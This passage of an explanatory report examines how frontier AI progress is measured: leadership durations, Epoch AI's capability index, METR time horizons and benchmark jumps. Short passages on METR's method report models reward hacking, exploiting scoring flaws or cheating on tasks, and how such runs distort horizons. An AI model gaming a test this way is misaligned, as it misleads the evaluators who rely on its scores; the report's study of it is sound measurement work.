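where *d* is the rise of the line between one release and the next and *b* is the size of the scatter. The table takes *b* as 1.5 points, which means that scores typically fall about 2 points above or below the average.

| Releases a year | Chance that a release sets a record | Records a year | Average lead | Average margin of a new record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 4.4 | 83 days | 2.7 points |
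| 12 | 49% | 5.8 | 63 days | 2.1 points |
| 30 | 23% | 7.0 | 52 days | 1.7 points |
| 60 | 12% | 7.5 | 49 days | 1.6 points |

The frontier gains 12 points a year in every row. Going from 6 releases a year to 30 shortens the average time a model stays the best by more than a third. It also makes the margin of each new record smaller, because the year's margins add up to the same 12 points. In this example there can never be more than eight records a year, so adding releases eventually has little effect, and almost all the extra ones fall short of the record.

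The model simplifies by treating each release as an independent draw, although a developer's next AI model usually builds on its last, and the true scatter is unknown. Still, it shows that leads of about seven weeks could arise just because more AI models are competing, without any change in the rate of progress. The length of leads is therefore poor evidence of whether progress is accelerating.

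Measurement error also causes some lead changes. In Epoch AI's September list, models took the lead by a median of 2 points, but the 90% confidence intervals of the most recent leaders extend about 3 points either side. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. It says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

As on the ECI, margins are small on the Arena leaderboard, which gives models Elo ratings based on people's votes. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, four companies' best models were within 25 points of each other in March 2026. Under the standard Elo formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. With the leading models this close, a modest improvement from any of the four companies is enough to change the order.

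### What a short lead means for studying a model

Study time is the time a group of researchers has with a model before its successor is released. It can be much longer than the model's lead. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the ECI for about two weeks on Epoch AI's dates, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro 238 days after first releasing 2.5 Pro. Claude 3 Opus led for 40 days, and the next Opus model came 444 days after its release. When a rival takes the record, the old model usually stays on sale, and its developer can keep learning from it and apply the lessons to the next one.

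Aigazine reports that after losing first place on LMArena, most models stay in the top five for up to five months and in the top ten for around seven. But Tunguz reports that five months after people start using a model, only between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of them still use it. Researchers can run experiments on an old model for as long as its developer offers it, but as usage falls, they may see less of how people use or misuse it in practice.

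The length of the lead matters more for researchers outside the companies who always want to study the most capable model, such as a government institute looking for dangerous abilities that no earlier model had. On the ECI record, they have had about seven weeks with each leading model. When one company's model replaces another's, they may also have to start again with a system they know less well. Some of their earlier findings would probably carry over when the new leader comes from the same developer, as it did in eight of the 17 cases.

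Researchers who want to cover every developer have the hardest task. In the example of five companies that each release a model every 60 days, a single team that studies one model at a time has 12 days for each. Five teams, each assigned to one company, would have 60 days per model, but a rival could still release a better model while a team is studying the best one.

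## How much does each release add on a combined capability index?

The highest ECI score rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The median gain per record-setting release was 2 points. Whether that is a large gain depends on how Epoch AI calculates the scores.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

According to Epoch AI, the best models score close to full marks on most benchmarks within one to three years, so those benchmarks stop being useful for comparing them. Researchers call this saturation. Few tests that challenged GPT-4 can still distinguish between the models of late 2026, so the index has to link old tests to new ones.

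It does this by assuming that each model has one general ability, its ECI score, and that each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale. The expected result of a model on a benchmark is then

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

where *s* is the steepness of that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A stronger model should score more, and the steepness determines how quickly its result approaches 100%.

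Epoch AI's software estimates the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known results. This works because many models have taken several of the same tests. GPT-5 mini, for example, solved 78% of the competition maths questions in OTIS Mock AIME but only 19% of the much harder FrontierMath problems.

An invented example shows how the linking works. Suppose model A scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and both tests have a steepness of 0.2. By the formula, A's ability is about 7 points above the old test's difficulty and 7 points below the new test's, so the new test is about 14 points harder. Model B takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, about 7 points above A's. The formula predicts that B would score 94% on the old test.

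These calculations give differences between models but no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Developers may publish only their flattering results, but the other two sources reduce this bias. Correcting for developers that optimise a model for particular benchmarks is harder, and this optimisation can make a release look like a bigger general improvement than it was.

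A combined score also hides differences between subjects. Epoch AI calculates separate maths and software engineering scores on the same scale as the general one. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. Astra therefore scored 2 points higher than Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points lower in software engineering.

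### What a gap of ten points means

Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores ten points higher than Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). Epoch AI describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a ten-point gain takes about eight and a half months at that rate.

The effect on a benchmark depends on its difficulty and steepness. The table shows the formula applied to two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150.

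| Model's ECI score | Result on a steep benchmark (*s* = 0.2) | Result on a shallow benchmark (*s* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2% | 12% |
| 140 | 12% | 27% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 88% | 73% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |

Moving from 150 to 160 on the index raises a model's score on the steep benchmark by 38 percentage points, while moving from 160 to 170 raises it by only 10. A typical record adds 2 points to the index, which would take a model from 50% to 60% on the steep benchmark, or from 50% to 55% on the shallow one. A user may well notice such a gain on tasks that the old model got right about half the time, but there is little room for improvement on tasks that it nearly always got right.

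One can also convert the points into task length. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so ten points would mean tasks four times as long. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to using ECI scores to project time horizons. He argues, based on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that the projections greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. His objection doesn't affect comparisons between ECI scores, but it does count against reading ten points as a fourfold gain in usefulness at work.

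### The record-setting steps

The table lists every record-setting release from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, using only the scores Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September 2026. The steps are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Released | ECI score | 90% interval | Step from previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 |
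| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 |
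| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
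| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

The steps to o1-mini and o1 together added 12.7 points, more than a third of the gain since GPT-4, while the other 15 steps averaged 1.6 points. These models were among the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as the larger o1-preview, which scored 0.9 points lower. The smaller model was particularly good at maths and programming, so the mix of benchmarks may have favoured it.

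Longer waits between records haven't reliably brought larger gains. Claude 3 Opus came 352 days after GPT-4 and added 0.3 points, while o3 came 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and added 2.4.

Most of the steps are too small to measure well. For ten of the fifteen new record-holders that have a 90% interval, the previous record lies inside that interval. The order of two models may still be more certain than this suggests, because they are usually scored on many of the same tests and some errors raise or lower both scores together.

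Refitting the index can change the size of a step considerably, even when the models themselves haven't changed. An earlier 2026 edition from Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, 1.6 points above GPT-5.4 Pro. By September the step had doubled to 3.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in the earlier edition, more than any model released before it, but 154.6 in September, which was no longer a record.

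Records are also a poor measure of how much one developer's models improve. Anthropic's six gains from Opus 4 to Opus 5 were 1.4, 5.5, 5.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points. The average of 3.1 is well above the typical increase in the record, although none of these models set a record. Claude Opus 4.5 made the largest gain, but Gemini 3 Pro had set a higher score six days earlier. The Chinese developer Moonshot gained 6.3 points in the 87 days between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, and still scored more than 5 points below the leader. Trailing developers can probably make larger gains because others have already shown what works.

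Tunguz found that the larger steps on another combined index, from Artificial Analysis, come about once a quarter. The pace is similar on the ECI, where nine records added at least 2 points from September 2024 to April 2026, one every 74 days on average. A researcher who studied only the models behind these larger steps would have skipped three of the 12 records in that period.

Artificial Analysis scores also depend on how much computing power a model may use on each question. Claude Fable 5.2 led that index in November 2026 with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it led only at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. The Pro setting also added 3 points to GPT-5.5's score on the ECI.

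### Scores since September 2026

The scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 come from a slightly later edition of the index than the one in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 in that later edition and 161.1 in the September edition, so the top of the scale probably drifted up by about a point. After adjusting for this drift, both September releases look like ordinary gains of 1 or 2 points.

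Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November and noted that this was above the pre-Astra trend. On the trend in the September edition, the best model would score about 168 on that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. A rise from 166 to 174 in 67 days would be the largest step since GPT-4.

That comparison is doubtful because the method changed during the autumn. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version that estimates uncertainty on a firmer basis and compares models directly. The new version calculates how probable each possible set of scores is, given all the results, and therefore how probable it is that one model is better than another. If Globaia's chart uses the new method, its lower score for GPT-4 suggests that the whole scale has stretched, which may account for part of the jump to 174.

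Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, raises a related problem. The formula predicts a score of 100% only for a model of infinite ability, so anyone fitting it to a perfect result has to replace that result with a slightly lower one, a step known as clipping. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, replacing 100% with 99% puts a model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while replacing it with 99.9% puts the model 35 points above. Other benchmarks dilute the effect, but it probably grows as the best models get full marks on more tests, and it affects the newest models' scores most.

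### Whole-number generations

Score gains between whole-number versions are large enough to distinguish from measurement error. The next table uses the scores and release dates from the September edition, except for GPT-6 Astra, whose score of 166 comes from the later edition. Both editions fix GPT-5's score at 150, so only Astra's score can shift.

| Generation | Capability jump | Days | Points a year |
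|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 877 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 392 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 16.5 | 448 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 | 18.6 | 428 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Pro | 18.7 | 420 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 17.4 | 286 | 22.3 |

OpenAI's gain on the index shrank by a third between the two generations, but its rate of progress rose by half because it released GPT-6 Astra after less than half the previous interval.

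Given the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was between 20 and 29 points, or 8 to 12 points a year. If Astra's score is uncertain by 3 points either way, like those of other recent leaders, the rate of gain to Astra was between 12 and 18 points a year. These ranges meet only at 12, so the rate probably rose, but by an uncertain amount. The average from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also combines a slow first year with a much faster second one.

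Anthropic's and Google's figures are less dramatic. Anthropic's jump and rate both rose slightly from one generation to the next. Google's jump shrank a little while its rate rose by more than a third. Google's first jump would probably be smaller if it were measured from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but Epoch AI's list has no score for that model, so the first row starts from the mid-sized Gemini 1.0 Pro.

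Five of the six jumps are between 16 and 19 points. Developers may be waiting for roughly that much improvement before they use a new whole number, although this is based on only six cases from three companies. The GPT-5 to GPT-6 jump is far larger than what customers gained on 3 September 2026, because they could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra scored about 4 points more. That is a large step for a single OpenAI flagship, but only a quarter of what Brockman's phrase "generational leap" might suggest.

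### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the model was well above the nearly straight line that the company's earlier models had followed. Anthropic calculated this version from outside and internal benchmarks, so its scores don't match the public ones.

Anthropic's estimate of how much faster its models were improving depended heavily on when it assumed the change began. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it began with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, more than fourfold. At that higher rate, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have brought more than eight months of progress at the earlier rate.

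The gap between the two scores implies a smaller speedup than the fourfold estimate. Opus 4.6 scores about 153 on Anthropic's chart, and The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at 159.2 on the same index. That gain of about 6 points equals nearly five months of progress at the old rate. The fourfold estimate is much higher because it rests almost entirely on one model, and with so few releases after the supposed change, one strong result can determine the slope.

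Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry's claims, replied that Mythos Preview lay near the existing trend. He and Anthropic can both be right, because Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier models, which had trailed the leaders. In the September edition, Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, which is 2 points below the frontier's trend line on its release date. That score is also about 2 points higher than on Anthropic's chart. Adding the same difference to Mythos Preview's score gives about 161, or 1.7 points above the trend line for April. That would put it six or seven weeks ahead of the trend, well inside the range that Epoch AI would expect for a new record. This conversion between scales is crude and could easily be off by a point or two.

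Later releases support the more modest interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, scored in line with Anthropic's earlier trend. Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model from the same larger class as Mythos Preview, scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the frontier trend.

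## How much longer are the tasks that each new model can complete?

METR (2026) estimates that in March 2023 GPT-4 could complete about half the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes, and that in August 2025 GPT-5 could complete about half of those that take about three and a half hours. This measure, called the time horizon, expresses capability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than the 23.8 ECI points that separate the two models. But the time horizon has grown so quickly that METR now struggles to find tasks long enough to measure the newest models.

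### How METR measures a time horizon

No single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks, as the newsletter Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One has 66 software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has machine learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR has used it to enlarge the collection.

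METR measures how long a task is by paying skilled professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If one tester needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

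A model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Afterwards METR's staff check the runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and re-score them where necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task. One can write it as

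success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ *h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is the steepness. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, with the logarithm of task length in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The table shows two invented models that both have a 50% horizon of 4 hours.

| Task length | Success rate of a model with a steep curve (*k* = 1) | Success rate of a model with a shallow curve (*k* = 0.5) |
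|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The first model's is 1 hour and the second's is 15 minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can have 80% horizons that differ fourfold. In METR's data the 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% ones but have grown at a similar rate. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

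METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. In its original paper (Kwa et al., March 2025), this exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

### Why the horizon is not the time a model can work alone

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs to complete it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in three hours, or fail at it. A model can also run for days without having a long horizon. For example, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

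A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first suite of tasks. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with the last group.

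METR's testers also start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code may need far less time. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. A task that METR rates at 40 hours might then take 4 hours for the person who would normally do it.

Nathan Witkin also argues, in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks are unrealistic because software scores them automatically, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. METR had acknowledged this problem in its paper. Witkin adds that the group of human testers is too small and unrepresentative to support the conclusions that people draw from the graph.

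These objections affect the trend only if the errors are proportionally different for short and long tasks. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But if only the times for tasks of more than an hour were twice as long as they should be, GPT-5's horizon would halve and GPT-4's would stay the same. The average doubling time between the two models would then be 178 days instead of 148. Errors are more likely in METR's long tasks, since it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

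### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. They noted that progress might have been faster since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 was possible, but GPT-5 fell well short.

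In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time for task length since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old figures for the oldest models. For models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 from 109 to 89. METR attributes the change to new estimates for individual models, which fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speedup comes from the choice of tasks.

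On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming extreme. The penalty matters most for models that solve nearly every task, because their results give little evidence of how long a task must be before they start to fail. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 to 12 hours. Metavert gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, almost the same as before, probably because METR had added several strong models.

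METR enlarged the suite again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, which cover publicly available models and skills relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the best models' horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It also says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Neither secondhand figure has a margin of error.

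| When METR published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| After the March 2026 correction | since 2023 | 129 days | 7.1 times |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

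Much of the variation comes from the year in which the trend line starts. On the January suite, OpenAI's horizon grew from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to about 5 with GPT-4o, half a doubling in 426 days. It then reached 121 minutes with o3, which is 4.6 doublings in 338 days, or one every 73 days. From o3 to GPT-5, the pace slowed to one doubling every 137 days. A trend line that starts in 2023 averages the slow early period with the fast growth that came with reasoning models, while one that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period.

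The November figure of 3.6 months lies between these two trends, so whether the horizon is growing faster than it was in January depends on which January figure one uses. Press reports can make the comparison more confusing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is roughly the later trend for models since 2023.

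The reported working week can also be checked against the older trends. GPT-6 Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5, which had a horizon of 3.6 hours in January's table. Doubling every 131 days would have given Astra a horizon of about 28 hours, and doubling every 89 days would have given it 77. Doubling every 3.6 months would have given it 43 hours, close to a working week. The check is rough because the November suite contains different tasks and GPT-5 may have a different horizon on it.

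### What each release adds

METR's January table makes it possible to measure the same models on both suites. The horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Release | Horizon on the first suite | Horizon on the January 2026 suite | Confidence interval on the January suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
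| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The next table gives each capability jump in doublings, calculated from two time horizons measured on the same task suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, it uses METR's original figure of 14.5 hours because the other January figures also predate the March correction.

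| Step | Days | Doublings on the first suite | Doublings on the January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | 186 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 | – | 1.4 |

Changing the tasks added 1.3 doublings to the increase in task length from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Combining GPT-4's old value of 5.4 minutes with GPT-5's new value of 214 minutes gives 5.3 doublings, which neither suite supports. The corrected results changed the increase again. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which is 5.5 doublings.

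At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 ECI points per doubling, the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would come to 4.8 doublings, very close to the result on METR's first suite.

Smaller steps are much less certain. The confidence intervals for o3 and GPT-5, for example, overlap widely. The pace also varies from one record to the next. The horizon grew by 0.6 doublings in the 109 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and then by 1.4 doublings in the next 73 days.

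OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a flagship about every 67 days. If the horizon doubles every 110 days and each company keeps pace with the frontier, a typical flagship should be able to complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as its predecessor could. An increase from 10 hours to 15 is easy to miss when the margin of error is a factor of two or more, so METR can measure the trend over several releases much better than the gain from one.

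### The shortage of long tasks

To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, which left only five that it always failed.

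As a result, the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, so the gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly four doublings. METR's David Rein, quoted by Timothy Lee, warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Human completion times are also scarce at this end of the scale. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a published horizon. The series therefore became less precise and less complete while new models were coming out about every two months.

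Cheating is another source of error. METR estimated three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model attempts 8-hour tasks ten times, succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Fitting the steep curve above to these runs alone gives three very different horizons, depending on how the cheating is scored.

| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
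|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% | 19 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 11 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 5 hours |

If a model exploits a loophole, the run can be counted as a failure because the model didn't do the task. But this probably understates what the model can do, because it might have succeeded honestly without the loophole. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for skills that the task was not meant to test.

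Even with enough tasks, the idea of a horizon may stop making sense beyond some length. Cotra points out that it is nearly impossible to split an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on the one before, but a team can usually divide a month-long software project into parts and finish sooner. Projects of several years may be little more than many shorter tasks put together. If that were entirely true, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by dividing up the work. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since planning the division of a six-month project so precisely might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a team, rather than one person, would need.

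Her own forecasts show how hard the horizon is to predict. In January 2026 she expected it to be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March she thought it would be more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure it. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is right, her January forecast was too low by September.

### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates a similar horizon for cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. It later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and newer models have since exceeded that trend as well.

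The two revisions resemble METR's, which also gave shorter doubling times as new models appeared. This is some evidence that METR's result doesn't depend entirely on its choice of tasks. But both organisations test the same leading models, and cyber tasks usually have a clear sign of success, such as gaining access to a system, so they offer little evidence about work whose quality is harder to check. A few models above a trend line can be the start of a faster trend or a single large step, and it takes several more releases to tell which.

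### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have nevertheless improved on the first of these tasks. METR calls newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best were "clearly below the bar". But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement. The two may mean different things by "the bar", since an evaluation can be competent without being one that METR's researchers would want to use.

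The difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a developer needs a way to tell whether the model succeeded. Software can check a program or a mathematical answer within seconds, but nobody can quickly check whether a model chose a good research question. Researchers measure time horizons mostly on tasks that are easy to check, so the results probably overstate how much a new model improves at tasks that are hard to check.

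Earlier work by METR, described in its *Notes*, also found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed the automatic checks on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in its researchers' real work in October 2026, far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest.

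No one has established a doubling time for work that needs judgement. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November update, expects such trends to remain hard to establish. People have to score each attempt, which is slow, and they may disagree about what counts as success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move to more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

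## Do single benchmarks show the same jumps?

Single benchmarks often show much bigger jumps than the combined index or the time horizon. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about 4 points on the ECI but scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Part of the difference arises because percentages exaggerate gains in the middle of the scale. Changes to a test can also raise scores even if the model has not improved.

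The table follows four benchmarks on which the best models did badly at first.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | over 90% (July 2026) | 14 months | over 87 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) | 14 months | about 93 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months | 62 |
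| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 8% (early 2025) | about 61% on the text-only part (September 2026) | about 20 months | about 53 |

ARC Prize, a foundation that develops tests of general intelligence, makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks from tasks that people can do without training. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver infers the rule behind a puzzle from a few examples. At least two members of the public solved each task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult maths problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. HLE has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 experts, according to Epoch AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, created it with the data company Scale AI.

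The biggest jumps came at different times on different benchmarks. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025, with 37.6%. The top score rose about 35 points in the half-year up to its release and more than 52 in the eight months after. FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared a month before GPT-5, and GPT-6 Astra set the benchmark's 97.6% record, so the whole rise falls within about one OpenAI generation.

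ARC-AGI-3 scores hardly moved until July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks after Sol's release, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. HLE scores have risen more gradually. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) lists a best text-only score of 18.6% on 1 April 2025. By late November 2026, the best score on the full exam, which includes questions with images, was 54.8%, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

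### Why percentage points mislead

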